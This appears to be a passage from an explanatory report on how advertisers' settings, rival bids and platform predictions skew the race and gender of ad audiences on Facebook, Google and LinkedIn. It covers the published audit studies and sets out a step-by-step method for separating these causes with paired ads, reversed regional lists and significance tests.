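Over the 31 weeks that Corpus and Koenecke analysed, men received 55.0% of impressions in the click campaign and 48.6% in the conversion campaign, excluding people whose gender Google could not infer. The agency's baseline was the state's population, which is half male. The click campaign consistently leaned male. The conversion campaign moved back and forth from week to week but leaned slightly towards women overall, by more than chance alone would explain.

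Corpus and Koenecke suggest that the difference came from how men and women responded. In the click campaign, men clicked on a larger share of the ads they saw, so software set to maximise clicks would tend to favour them. In the conversion campaign, women were slightly more likely to go on to use the website, so software set to maximise conversions would tend to favour men less. If this is right, the agency shifted its audience by more than six percentage points by choosing a different goal, without changing its targeting or the ads' message.

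Corpus and Koenecke offer this only as a hypothesis, because Google does not reveal how it bids. Response rates among people who saw the ads don't show how everyone else would have responded. The campaigns also targeted the same searches at the same time, so one may have taken viewers from the other. Randomly assigning each search to one campaign would have ruled this out. Even so, a gap that lasted 31 weeks is good evidence that the objective matters.

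Advertisers can't easily predict which objective will produce the most balanced audience. Corpus and Koenecke know of no theory that predicts which group will click more or convert more, and they recommend trying different objectives and recording the results.

### Location settings

Location settings affect the audience before any auction, because they determine who is eligible to see the ad. According to Zang's *How Facebook’s Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, an advertiser could choose a state, city, ZIP code or congressional district, or drop a pin on a map and target everyone within 1 to 50 miles. Where Black and white people live in different neighbourhoods, moving the pin changes the racial mix of the eligible audience.

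Suppose the hospital wants employees with short commutes and targets a circle that takes in all of District B but only half of District A. The circle contains 500 impressions in A and 1,000 in B, and 40% of the viewers are Black. With a bid of $8, the hospital wins 400 impressions in each district, so its audience is 50% Black. That is ten percentage points higher than the Black share of the people it targeted, but the same as the share in the two districts as a whole. The circle lowered the Black share, and the cheaper auctions in A raised it by the same amount. An auditor who looked only at the final audience would miss both effects.

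In 2017 ProPublica showed that housing advertisers could target mostly white ZIP codes in Brooklyn. It compared this to redlining, the practices that landlords, brokers and lenders once used to keep Black Americans out of white neighbourhoods. The 2019 settlements ended ZIP-code targeting for housing, job and credit ads and set a minimum targeting radius of 15 miles for them. A circle of that radius covers about 700 square miles, which makes it hard to single out a neighbourhood, but the advertiser still chooses the centre. Other advertisers can list up to 50,000 ZIP codes per ad, according to Meta's *Targeting Restrictions*.

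### Customer lists

An employer can also upload a list of its current staff or past applicants and ask the platform to find similar people. Facebook introduced Lookalike Audiences for this purpose. For housing, job and credit ads, it replaced them in 2019 with Special Ad Audiences, which matched people without using age, gender, ZIP code or several other profile details.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether leaving out those details made the audiences less biased. Using North Carolina voter records, which state each voter's race, they uploaded lists of 10,000 Black voters or 10,000 white voters and had Facebook build a similar audience from each. To estimate the racial mix of each new audience, they compared Facebook's forecasts of how many people an ad could reach in a day before and after excluding a separate list of 900,000 Black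 voters. They then did the same with 900,000 white voters. The drop in each forecast showed how many of those voters were in the audience.

| Race of uploaded list | Tool | Share of Black voters included | Share of white voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

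Both tools largely reproduced the racial makeup of the original list, and leaving out the sensitive details made little difference. The main limitation is that most people in the new audiences were not in the voter records, so their race was unknown. Sapiezynski and colleagues call the evidence on race suggestive rather than conclusive.

Zang repeated the test in January 2020 and January 2021, using a comparison sample of one million Black and one million white voters. Among the sampled voters who were in the Lookalike audience for a list of Black voters, 83% were Black in 2020 and 89% in 2021. The figures for Special Ad Audiences were 83% and 76%. The 2021 Lookalike figure rose to 94% when the uploaded list contained only Black voters who had typically Black names or lived in mostly Black ZIP codes.

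Zang could not see which signals Facebook used, but many could stand in for race. People of different races tend to visit different websites and follow different accounts, and most Americans' friends are of their own race. Software that selects people with similar habits and friends can therefore match people by race without any data on it.

An employer could easily cause this by accident. Sapiezynski and colleagues acted as a Facebook recruiter would, uploading a list of email addresses that might belong to Facebook employees, about 11,000 of which matched accounts. When they showed a job ad to the resulting Special Ad Audience, 88% of the viewers were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. The test covered gender and age but not race. An employer with a mostly white staff would run the same risk, and no change to its budget or bids could bring in people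 the tool had left out.

Special Ad Audiences no longer exist. The US government alleged that the tool discriminated by race and sex, and Meta's 2022 settlement with the Justice Department required the company to stop using it for housing ads by the end of that year. Meta announced in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* (Cormican, 2022) that it would also withdraw the tool for job and credit ads. Since March 2025, a rule in Meta's *Special Ad Categories* has also made some customer lists ineligible for housing, job and financial ads in the US, and advertisers have to certify or remove those lists.

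Meta still offers Lookalike Audiences, but they no longer strictly limit who sees many ordinary ads. When an advertiser asks for clicks, conversions or any of about twenty other results, Meta automatically shows the ad to people outside the Lookalike Audience if this lowers the cost per result, according to Meta's *Advantage Targeting*, updated in June 2026. Meta still applies the advertiser's limits on location, age and gender. This expansion should make the uploaded list matter less, and prices and predictions matter more, though neither Zang nor Sapiezynski and colleagues measured its effect.

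### One budget for several ads

Advertisers often run several versions of an ad and let the platform divide the budget between them. Meta's tool for this shows each version to some users and then moves money towards the version that gets the best response.

Sehgal and Svirsky (2024), in *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising*, tested the tool with Instagram ads for wedding photographers. They used six sets of four photos, each with matching pictures of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned models. In four of the sets, they used photo-editing software to change the skin tone in a single original picture. With the tool off, Meta spent almost the same amount on photos of lighter-skinned models ($124.52) as on photos of darker-skinned models ($124.40). With the tool on, it spent $159.43 and $89.70, so about 64% of the money went to photos of lighter-skinned models.

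Users' responses differed much less. When spending was equal, photos of lighter-skinned models received 1,273 likes and photos of darker-skinned models 1,227, a difference of about 4%. The tool tends to concentrate money on one photo. In five of the six sets, one photo received about two thirds of the budget or more, so a slight early lead may have been enough to decide the outcome.

This also makes the 64% figure less reliable than it looks. The experiment amounts to six contests. Lighter-skinned models got most of the money in four, the split was nearly even in one, and darker-skinned models got about three quarters of the money in the other. Sehgal and Svirsky call this part of their work exploratory because they had not registered it in advance. A repeat with many more photos would show whether the tool consistently favours lighter skin.

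The result measures how Meta divided spending between the ads, not the race of the people who saw them. That division changes the racial makeup of the overall audience only if the ads reach racially different audiences. Suppose the hospital runs two ads that cost the same per impression, one with a 40% Black audience and the other with a 60% Black audience. With equal spending, half of the viewers are Black. If the tool puts 64% of the money into the first ad, the Black share falls to about 47%. A shared budget can therefore cause a racial skew among viewers, but in this example a 14-point shift in spending lowers the Black share by only about 3 points.

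### Does the advertiser really choose?

One objection to blaming the advertiser's settings is that an advertiser who uses automated bidding never sees the individual bids. The hospital doesn't know which auctions it lost or what a larger budget would have bought. When it chose to spend $4.80, it didn't know that its audience would be 60% Black.

The agency had even less control. A marketing contractor designed its campaigns and held the data, and Corpus and Koenecke report that the agency had to get the figures through one-off support requests. It learned of the skew in its click campaign only after researchers analysed months of results.

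An advertiser's settings affect its audience even when it can't see the bids, but not seeing them limits what it can learn about that effect. To check the effect on gender, an advertiser can run the same ad with two budgets or two objectives and compare the reports, much as Ali and colleagues did. Meta's reports don't break down the audience by race, so the hospital could double its budget without finding out whether the racial mix of its audience had changed.

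## The case that the platform's predictions cause the skew

On Facebook, two different ads often reach different audiences even when the same advertiser runs them at the same time, with the same budget, and aims them at the same people. In a study by Ali and colleagues, one advertiser ran ads for lumber jobs and taxi drivers at once, aimed at the same list of people. The lumber ads went mostly to white men and the taxi ads mostly to Black users. Rival bids and the advertiser's settings alone would have produced similar audiences, so comparisons like this are the main evidence that the platform's predictions cause skew.

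### The paired-ads argument

Paired ads run at the same time with the same target audience, budget and settings, and differ only in the feature under test, such as the picture or the job on offer. They therefore compete against the same rival bids for the same mix of people online. If the delivery software did not use the ads' content, the people who saw each ad would have a similar racial makeup, though both groups could still be skewed.

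The two districts show why the comparison works. Suppose the hospital runs one ad for nursing assistants and another for laboratory technicians, and bids per click. Meta expects the same click rate from everyone, so each bid works out to $8 CPM in both districts. Leaving aside competition between the two ads, each reaches an audience that is 60% Black. Rival bids raise that share ten percentage points above the baseline for both ads, so their audiences don't differ from each other.

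If Meta halves its estimate of how likely Black viewers are to click on the technician ad, the hospital's offer for those viewers falls to $4 CPM.

| Impressions won | Nursing assistant ad | Technician ad |
|---|---|---|
| Black viewers, District A | 640 | 320 |
| White viewers, District A | 160 | 160 |
| Black viewers, District B | 80 | 40 |
| White viewers, District B | 320 | 320 |
| Black share of all impressions | 60% | 43% |

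Rival bids are the same in both columns, so they can't explain the 17-point gap. The market favoured Black viewers, but someone who looked only at the technician ad, whose audience was 43% Black, might conclude that it slightly favoured white viewers.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann make the same point in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024). If both ads in a pair reached a 60% Black audience because other advertisers bid more for white users, the researchers would not count that skew as bias in the delivery software. They count only the difference between the two ads' audiences. The platform may still place different bids for two ads with equal budgets, which limits how precisely a paired test can separate the effect of bids from the effect of the platform's predictions.

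### Inferring race from location

Facebook's reports show where viewers were but not their race, so Ali and colleagues used location as a proxy for race. They began with North Carolina's public voter records, which give the name, address and self-reported race of about 7.6 million people. They then divided the state's most populated media markets (groups of counties that the ratings company Nielsen defined for television) into two sets.

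They used these to compile lists of voters to upload to Facebook. The first list held only white voters from one set of regions and only Black voters from the other. An ad aimed at this list could reach nobody else, so the researchers counted a viewer in Raleigh as white and a viewer in Charlotte as Black, regardless of each region's actual racial mix.

| List | Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington | Charlotte, Greensboro and the two Greenville markets |
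|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 white voters | 400,000 Black voters |
| B (reversed) | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 white voters |
| C (larger) | 900,002 white voters | 892,097 Black voters |

The reversed list controls for regional differences. People in Charlotte might be more interested in a certain job than people in Wilmington, whatever their race. That would look like a racial difference with list A and like the opposite racial difference with list B, so adding the two results cancels it out.

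About 10% of deliveries fell outside the chosen regions, perhaps because people had moved or were travelling, and the researchers could not assign a race to those viewers. The first version of their paper gave a figure of 40% to 50%, which they later corrected. The proportion stayed much the same whatever they advertised, so these deliveries are unlikely to have created differences between ads. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, later cut the proportion to under 1% by using two whole states, Florida and North Carolina.

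The proxy is much better for comparing ads than for measuring one ad's audience. Facebook doesn't reveal how many Black and white voters on a list have accounts, and the two groups may use the site at different times. When Imana and colleagues repeated their college tests with whole states, the audience for one college's ad was about 52% Black with one list and 70% with the reversed list.

It also depends on recorded race, which few public sources provide. Auditors who lack it have to guess race, for instance from surnames and addresses. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) gives an example in which a real gap of seven percentage points between two ads shrinks to two points, and is no longer statistically significant, when the auditor builds the lists from guessed race. Failing to find skew with guessed race is therefore weak evidence that there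 is none.

### Albums and jobs

Ali and colleagues first tried the proxy on three harmless ads for lists of the previous year's best albums, using the same targeting and bidding strategy for each. The audience was 45% white for the ad for the top 30 albums of any kind, 80% white for the country ad, and 13% white for the hip-hop ad. They acknowledge that these differences may be relevance prediction working as intended, if Black and white users really do differ that much in their taste in music.

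They then advertised eleven kinds of job, from janitor to artificial intelligence developer, with links to real listings. Each job had five versions of the ad, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no person. All 55 ads ran for 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy, and with clicks as the objective.

The audience for the lumber ads was 72% white and 90% male, while the audience for the taxi ads was 75% Black. The janitor ads reached an audience that was more than 75% Black and more than 65% female, and the audience for the supermarket cashier ads was 85% female. When the researchers compared every pair of jobs, most of the differences in race and gender remained statistically significant after a strict correction for making 55 comparisons. The audiences for some housing ads also differed by race.

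Regional differences could have distorted the race results for albums and jobs, because both experiments used only list C, which has no reversed version. If people around Charlotte were more interested in taxi work than people around Raleigh, whatever their race, the taxi audience would have looked more Black than it was. A regional difference would have to be enormous to explain the gap between country and hip-hop, but it could account for a larger share of the smaller gaps between jobs. The gender results don't have this problem, because Facebook reports gender directly.

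### Skew before anyone responds

Even if an ad's content causes the difference, Facebook's software may not have predicted who would respond. It might show the ad to a balanced audience at first, then show it more often to people like those who clicked. Ali and colleagues ran several experiments to test this, all of which measured gender, not race.

"Discrimination through Optimization" reports that an ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male, while one about cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% female. To find out which part of the ad mattered, the researchers reduced both to a link with a blank picture and no text. These bare ads reached audiences that were 48% and 40% male. Adding the headline and text made little difference, but adding the picture brought back nearly all of the skew.

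The skew was there from the start of the run, before users had much chance to react. In another test, the researchers swapped the two pictures after about six and a half hours, and within an hour the proportions of men and women had almost reversed. Click rates among men and women hadn't changed significantly, so clicks probably didn't cause the reversal.

In the most telling experiment, researchers chose five images likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made copies that were about 98% transparent. On Facebook, the copies looked to people like blank white squares, but the files still held all the image data. The researchers ran ads with the ten visible images, the ten transparent copies and five truly blank images. All 25 ads had the same text, link and bidding strategy.

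Among users drawn from random phone numbers, the ads with masculine images reached an audience that was about 43% male, and those with feminine images reached one that was 39% male. When the researchers targeted all US users, the figures were roughly 60% and 45%. The near-invisible images produced the same skew as the visible ones, within the margin of error. Since viewers couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, Facebook's software must have classified the images itself and used the result to choose an audience.

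These tests also allow a rough comparison between the effects of ad content and budget on the audience's gender. Raising the daily budget from $1 to $50 lowered the share of men by more than ten percentage points, while changing the subject from bodybuilding to cosmetics lowered it by more than 65. But few ads are as stereotyped as those two. The near-invisible images shifted the share by between 4 and 15 percentage points, about as much as the budget did.

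### Jobs that need the same qualifications

Facebook could defend the skew in ads for lumberjack jobs by arguing that more men than women are qualified for them. US employment law allows some preferences based on genuine requirements of the job. In their 2021 audit, Imana and colleagues controlled for qualifications by pairing ads for jobs with similar requirements at employers whose workforces differed in gender makeup. If ad delivery depended only on qualifications, both ads in a pair would reach about the same proportion of women.

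| Job | More male workforce | More female workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over half of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 17.9% of these jobs at car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of these jobs at jewellery stores) |

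The researchers ran each pair on both Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, with $50 per ad and neutral text and pictures. They repeated every test with three audiences. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so they inferred it from each viewer's county, the same way Ali and colleagues had inferred race.

On Facebook, all nine tests showed a statistically significant skew that matched the existing workforces. Women made up a larger share of the audience for the Instacart ad than for the Domino's ad, for example. The researchers had asked Facebook to optimize these ads for conversions, which means showing them to people likely to take a step such as applying. When they asked Facebook only to reach as many people as possible, the gaps were smaller, but seven of the nine tests still showed a significant skew. The advertiser's objective therefore added to the skew but wasn't its only source.

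On LinkedIn, eight of the nine tests showed no significant skew, and the ninth, for sales jobs, only just crossed the threshold. This suggests that an ad platform can deliver job ads without Facebook's pattern, but it doesn't rule out a small skew. LinkedIn hides the location of viewers in counties where an ad reached two people or fewer, so in one round the researchers couldn't infer gender for 31% to 44% of impressions. Among the rest, women accounted for 54% of the Instacart impressions and 49% of the Domino's impressions. That gap is in the expected direction, but with fewer than 500 usable impressions per ad, it could easily be chance. In the same round, the gap for sales jobs was about as large and in the opposite direction.

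The design rules out qualifications as an explanation for the Facebook results, but it can't rule out interest. Women might prefer to drive for Instacart for reasons unrelated to their qualifications.

### The person in the picture

The clearest later evidence on race comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who changed only the person shown in an ad. In April 2022 they ran an ad for a university's careers guide on Facebook with 100 stock photos of people of different ages, genders and races. They targeted each version at two lists, one the reverse of the other, so regional differences can't explain the results.

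Photos of Black people reached an audience that was 73.8% Black, compared with 56.3% for photos of white people. Since stock photos also differ in clothing, lighting and expression, the researchers then generated artificial faces with software, so they could change a face's apparent race while keeping the rest of the picture nearly the same. The gap was wider with these images, as artificial faces of Black adults reached an audience that was 81% Black and those of white adults reached one that was 50% Black.

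They also put the artificial faces into ads that they declared to Facebook as job ads. The skew was smaller but still statistically significant. In one case, two ads that ran at the same time with the same budget and target audience reached audiences that were 56% and 29% white. Facebook's software could therefore show an employer's ad to fewer white people if it pictured a Black worker to attract a wider range of applicants, and to fewer Black people if it pictured a white worker.

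### For-profit and public colleges

Between April 2023 and April 2024, Imana and colleagues used the matched-pair design, earlier applied to gender skew in job ads, to test for racial skew in college ads on Meta. They chose education partly because critics accuse for-profit colleges of aiming their marketing at Black students, who often leave with heavy debts and poor job prospects. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges in the US and 14% at public ones.

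Each pair consisted of a for-profit college and a public one. One pair was Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% are. The others were American InterContinental University (29% Black) with Fort Hays State University (2%), and Monroe College (42%) with Arizona State University (7%). None of the colleges was very selective, and all offered online degrees, so a viewer's grades or distance from campus should have mattered little.

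The researchers first used neutral ads that showed the college's logo or campus and had nearly identical headlines. They ran each pair of ads on two audiences of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters, with the regions reversed in the second. The for-profit college's ad reached a larger proportion of Black users in all six tests, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The exception was one of the two tests of American InterContinental and Fort Hays State, the pair with the smallest difference in Black enrolment.

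The researchers then switched to pictures from the colleges' own advertising. The for-profit colleges' ads more often showed Black faces and the public colleges' ads more often showed white ones, so they chose pictures to match. The skew increased for every pair, and all three pairs showed a significant difference. For Strayer and Colorado State, the gap in the Black share of the audience was 7 percentage points in one test with neutral ads and 11 points in one with realistic ads.

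The last tests used ads for DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. Again, each reached a larger proportion of Black users than the public university it was paired with, and two of the three differences were significant. DeVry's ad reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's.

These gaps are far smaller than those between country and hip-hop, but they are more informative about ordinary ads. Online degrees from two unselective colleges seem like similar offers, and the neutral ads gave viewers little race-related reason to prefer one. Still, the colleges' names differ, and Black users may be more familiar with Strayer than white users. The researchers accept that familiarity with a college or ties to its graduates could affect an ad's relevance to someone.

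They suggest that the software learned the pattern from past advertising. If for-profit colleges spent years aiming their ads at Black people, Meta's records would contain many Black users who had clicked on such ads or visited the colleges' websites. Software that scores people partly by what similar users have done would then give other Black users a higher score for the next for-profit college ad, even if the new advertiser targeted both races equally. It could do this without a record of anyone's race. In a test by Sapiezynski and colleagues, Special Ad Audiences similarly turned a list of men into an audience that was over 95% male without using data on gender.

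### Newer systems and other platforms

The job results come from experiments in 2019, 2021 and 2022, on systems that Meta has since changed. In 2023 Meta introduced the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which now adjusts the audiences of housing, job and credit ads. Imana and colleagues examined VRS separately in 2025. The college tests are more recent than the job experiments, and VRS didn't cover education ads when they ran.

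Evidence from elsewhere is thinner and mostly concerns gender. According to Imana and colleagues, the research group AlgorithmWatch reproduced the findings on job ads with European users in 2020. On Google Search, Corpus and Koenecke kept the ads the same and changed only the objective, so their campaigns don't test how Google treats content. On Instagram, which Meta also owns, Sehgal and Svirsky ran cropped and uncropped versions of the same wedding photos. Women made up 80% to 84% of the people who saw the uncropped photos but only 39% to 53% of those who saw the cropped ones. The researchers caution that users' own choices may have contributed to the difference.

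*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) examines the ads that real people saw. Among ads with only default targeting, the share that was deceptive was one to five percentage points higher for Hispanic participants. The study attributes this to Facebook's delivery software. But ads with default targeting still face rival bids, and if advertisers of reputable products bid less for Hispanic users, deceptive ads with low bids would win more of those auctions. Without paired ads, the data can't separate the two explanations.

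### What if the predictions are right?

Paired ads show that the software treats content differently for different groups, but not that the software is wrong to expect different responses from them. When The Intercept asked Facebook about the 2021 findings on gender, a spokesperson said the system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in". On this view, the skew reflects users' own preferences, and showing lumber jobs to people who don't want them would waste the employer's money and the users' time.

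The argument has some force, because even accurate predictions can skew an audience. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of white and Black users, and 20% of the white users and 10% of the Black users would click on an ad. If the software identifies those people perfectly and shows the ad to all of them and nobody else, two thirds of the audience will be white. As *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains, even a perfectly accurate system can violate statistical parity, the standard under which each group is equally likely to see an ad. The system in this example would still meet another standard, equality of opportunity, under which people who would click on the ad are equally likely to see it whichever group they belong to. In general, no system can satisfy every such standard at once.

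At least one set of Facebook's predictions must have been wrong. Facebook sent white squares to more men when the image files contained a faint picture that only a computer could detect, but a picture people can't see doesn't make an ad more attractive to men. These ads were designed to trick the system, so they don't tell us how accurate its predictions are for normal ads.

Accurate predictions can also deny people an opportunity, because the auction goes to the highest total value. Suppose an employer bids 40 cents per click for everyone, and Meta correctly predicts that 2.05% of white users and 1.95% of Black users will click. Ignoring ad quality, the employer's bid is worth $8.20 per thousand impressions for white users and $7.80 for Black users. If every rival offers $8, the employer wins every auction for white users and none for Black users. Out of 10,000 Black users, 195 would have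 clicked on the ad, but none of them sees it. This result fails both standards, even though the prediction is correct and the two groups are almost equally interested.

Real predictions vary from person to person and rival bids are more spread out, so the outcome would seldom be this extreme. But the example shows that a skewed audience doesn't imply an equally large difference in interest. If the audience for a lumber job ad is 72% white, it doesn't follow that 72% of the people who want lumber jobs are white. The example also shows that the skew depends on both predictions and competing bids, since the small difference in click rates matters so much only because rival bids fall between the two offers.

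The people who miss out have little chance to correct this. A woman who wants to read the ads in a men's magazine can buy a copy. But as Ali and colleagues point out, a Facebook user whom the software predicts is uninterested in lumber work can't see or change that prediction, and doesn't know which ads are missing. The employer also doesn't know that this user is missing its ad.

Aleksandra Korolova, a computer scientist at Princeton who worked on the 2019, 2021 and 2024 experiments, rejects Facebook's defence on two grounds. She told The Intercept that outsiders can't tell whether the software reflects what a person wants or repeats biases in its training data. It may also wrongly treat clicks as a sign that someone wants to apply. She puts the burden of proof on Meta, which has the data. Her second objection, which would hold even if the predictions were perfect, is that society has decided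 that past patterns should not determine who gets an opportunity through some kinds of advertising. For example, it is illegal to withhold ads for homes in white neighbourhoods from Black buyers, however few Black people have lived there before.

The first objection raises a factual question that Meta could answer, but the second is a moral one that more data wouldn't settle. Outsiders can't check equality of opportunity because they would need to know how many people would have clicked on an ad they never saw. Meta could check it by showing a set of job ads to a random sample of the targeted users, regardless of their predicted response, and comparing how many Black and white users clicked and then applied.

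## How to separate the advertiser's, the market's and the platform's part

Suppose the hospital's ad for nursing assistants has reached an audience that is 60% Black, and the hospital wants to know why. It can't see rival bids or Meta's predictions, but it can run more ads, changing one thing at a time, and compare the audiences.

| Comparison | What a difference points to | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
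| The real ad and a neutral ad, run together | The platform's response to the ad's content | The neutral ad has content too |
| The same ad with different budgets | The advertiser's budget, where one group costs more to reach | A bigger budget also gives the software more clicks to learn from |
| The same ad with different objectives | The advertiser's objective, where predicted responses differ | The ads may compete with each other |
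| The same ad on lists with the regions reversed | Regional differences that look like racial ones | The regions may differ in more than one way |
| The same test on fresh lists | Chance | Rival bids may have changed in the meantime |

An outsider can't change what rivals bid, so the hospital has to infer the market's part from how its audience changes with its budget. Every comparison also relies on the location proxy to infer viewers' race.

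### Fixing the baseline

The hospital should choose its baseline before it looks at the results, or it may settle on the one that makes its ad look best. Suppose it uploads a list of 10,000 Black and 10,000 white voters, and 6,000 of the Black voters and 5,000 of the white voters have Facebook accounts. If half of those Black users and 40% of those white users open the app while the ad is running, the ad can reach 3,000 Black users and 2,000 white users. An audience that is 60% Black is then skewed relative to the uploaded list, which is 50% Black, but not relative to the users who were online.

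The hospital can check only part of this. In 2019 Facebook told Ali and colleagues how many accounts matched their lists of phone numbers, but not how many matched their voter lists, which combined several personal details. If a platform reports such counts, an advertiser can upload Black and white voters' phone numbers as separate lists and compare the match rates. Finding out who was online is harder, but running the ad for a full day at least covers the hours when each group is most active.

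Because of these unknowns, Ali and colleagues counted only differences between paired ads as skew.

### The 2019 housing ads

Ali and colleagues' housing experiment shows how much the baseline matters. They advertised homes for rent and for sale in North Carolina, with wording and pictures that suggested either a cheap property or a luxurious one. At the same time, they ran a generic ad that didn't mention housing and linked to google.com. All the ads ran for 12 hours with the same bidding strategy and clicks as the objective. Each ran on two lists with the regions reversed, so regional tastes in housing can't explain the results.

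| Ad | Black share of audience | Measured from 50% | Measured from the generic ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic ad | About 72% | 22 points above | – |
| Luxury rentals | Over 72% | 22 points above | About the same |
| Cheap houses for sale | 51% | 1 point above | About 21 points below |

Measured from 50%, the ad for luxury rentals looks heavily skewed and the ad for cheap houses looks fair. The generic ad reverses this verdict. Facebook showed the luxury rentals to about the same racial mix as an ad with nothing to do with housing, while something about the cheap houses led it to show that ad to far fewer Black users. An investigator who started from 50% would have blamed the wrong ad. (These figures come from the version of the paper that the researchers revised for publication. News stories from April 2019 relied on the first version and may give different ones.)

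Several factors could explain the generic ad's 72%. More of the Black voters may have had accounts or been online during those 12 hours. Rival advertisers may have bid less for them. Facebook may also have expected them to click more often on a link to Google, since even a generic ad has some content. In the same study, ads with blank pictures and no text reached audiences with different shares of men when they linked to different websites.

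Another ad that the researchers considered neutral, for the top 30 albums of the year, reached an audience that was about 55% Black. That ad ran on a different list at a different time, so the 17-point gap between the two neutral ads can't be traced to a single cause. Because results can differ this much, an advertiser can't rely on a neutral ad's result from an earlier campaign and has to run the neutral ad alongside the real one. Running two or three different neutral ads would show how closely their results agree.

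The hospital also has to declare its neutral ad as a job ad. Meta's Variance Reduction System now adjusts the audiences of declared ads, so comparing a declared ad with an undeclared one would mix the effects of that system and the content. Corpus and Koenecke note that advertisers can choose to put other ads in these special categories.

### Changing only the budget or the objective

If every group cost the same to reach, raising the budget would enlarge the audience without changing each group's share of it. If the shares change when only the budget changes, that is evidence that some groups cost more to reach than others. In the 2019 experiment, for example, the share of men fell as the budget rose.

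Finding no change in the audience proves less than finding one. In the two-district market, rivals bid twice as much on average in District B, yet the hospital's audience stays 60% Black at every budget up to $7.50, so a test with budgets of $2 and $4 would find no change. The hospital needs to test a wide range of budgets. In the 2019 experiment, the largest was fifty times the smallest. The hospital should also ask for views rather than clicks. Predicted clicks then matter less, so the audience is less likely to shift just because a bigger budget has given the software more clicks to learn from.

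Next, the hospital can keep the budget fixed and run the same ad twice, once optimized for views and once for clicks. If the audiences differ, predicted responses are affecting who sees the ad. The difference probably understates the platform's part, because the platform still uses some of the ad's content when optimizing for views. Imana and colleagues found this for gender in their 2021 tests of job ads.

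Two versions of an ad that run at once may bid against each other for the same people. To avoid this, Ali and colleagues split random phone numbers into separate lists. They also repeated some experiments on all US users, where their ads could compete, and found similar gender skews, so the problem may be small. People on one list may attract higher rival bids than people on the other, but random assignment makes the lists alike on average. If the hospital instead tried a small budget in one city and a large budget in another, it couldn't tell the effect of the budget from the effect of local competition.

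### Reversing the regions and repeating the test

Running each ad on a list and its reverse lets the hospital average out regional differences. If its ad reaches an audience that is 54% Black on one list and 66% Black on the reversed list, the average is 60%. An auditor who used only one list would be wrong by about six percentage points.

The hospital also has to rule out chance. Auditors usually compare two ads with this statistic:

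**Z = difference between the two shares ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]**

Here p is the group's share of both audiences combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people the two ads reached. Ali and colleagues treated a difference as significant if Z was at least 2.58. Imana and colleagues used 1.64 in their college tests because they were testing for skew in one direction and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm.

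Suppose the hospital's real ad reaches a 60% Black audience and its neutral ad reaches a 55% Black audience. If each ad reaches 500 people, Z is 1.6, which fails both standards. At 1,000 people per ad, Z is 2.3, which passes only the looser one. At 2,000, Z is 3.2, which passes both. Reaching 2,000 people costs at least $30 per ad at $15 per thousand impressions.

The formula treats each viewer as an independent draw, which isn't quite right. The same person may see both ads, and a few early clicks may steer the rest of a run towards one group. A large Z from a single run is weaker evidence than the same result on several fresh lists. Imana and colleagues drew their lists from a much larger pool of voters and used different people for their trial runs, so that one test wouldn't affect the next. They also applied Holm's method, which sets a stricter standard when an auditor runs several tests,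 because each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

The full procedure tests two ads, two budgets and two objectives, which make eight combinations. Running each on a list and its reverse takes 16 ads, and doing everything three times takes 48. At an average of $50 per ad, the hospital would spend $2,400 to audit one job ad. Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on their whole study. Corpus and Koenecke argue that the cost and effort of such audits keep real advertisers from using them.

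### Why the parts need not add up

Even someone who could see every bid and prediction might not be able to say how much of a skew comes from the market and how much from the platform. For example, suppose that in the two-district market, Meta expects people in District B to be 50% more likely to click than people in District A. This raises the hospital's effective bid in B from $8 to $12 CPM and leaves its bid in A at $8. The table gives the Black share of the audience with and without this prediction, and with and without the extra competition in B.

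| | Rivals in B bid as they do in A | Rivals in B bid up to $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta expects the same response everywhere | 50% | 60% |
| Meta expects more clicks in B | 46.7% | 54.3% |

The Black share of the audience ends up at 54.3%, which is 4.3 percentage points above the 50% baseline. If we start from the top left and add the competition first, the market raises the share by 10 points and the platform's prediction then lowers it by 5.7. If we add the prediction first, it lowers the share by 3.3 points and the market then raises it by 7.6. Both calculations are correct, but the amounts attributed to the market and the platform depend on the order.

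The two effects interact because the number of wins a higher bid adds depends on what rivals bid. When no rival in B bids more than $10, a $12 bid wins every auction there, but its last $2 adds no wins. The hospital's wins in B rise by a quarter, from 800 to 1,000. When rivals bid up to $20, the whole increase in the hospital's bid adds wins, and they rise by half, from 400 to 600. The prediction therefore changes the audience more when competition is stronger.

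An analyst could average the two orders, a method known as the Shapley value, which attributes 8.8 points to the market and −4.5 to the prediction. These numbers add up to 4.3, but no actual change to the system would produce either of them, so the average divides responsibility rather than forecasting the effect of a change.

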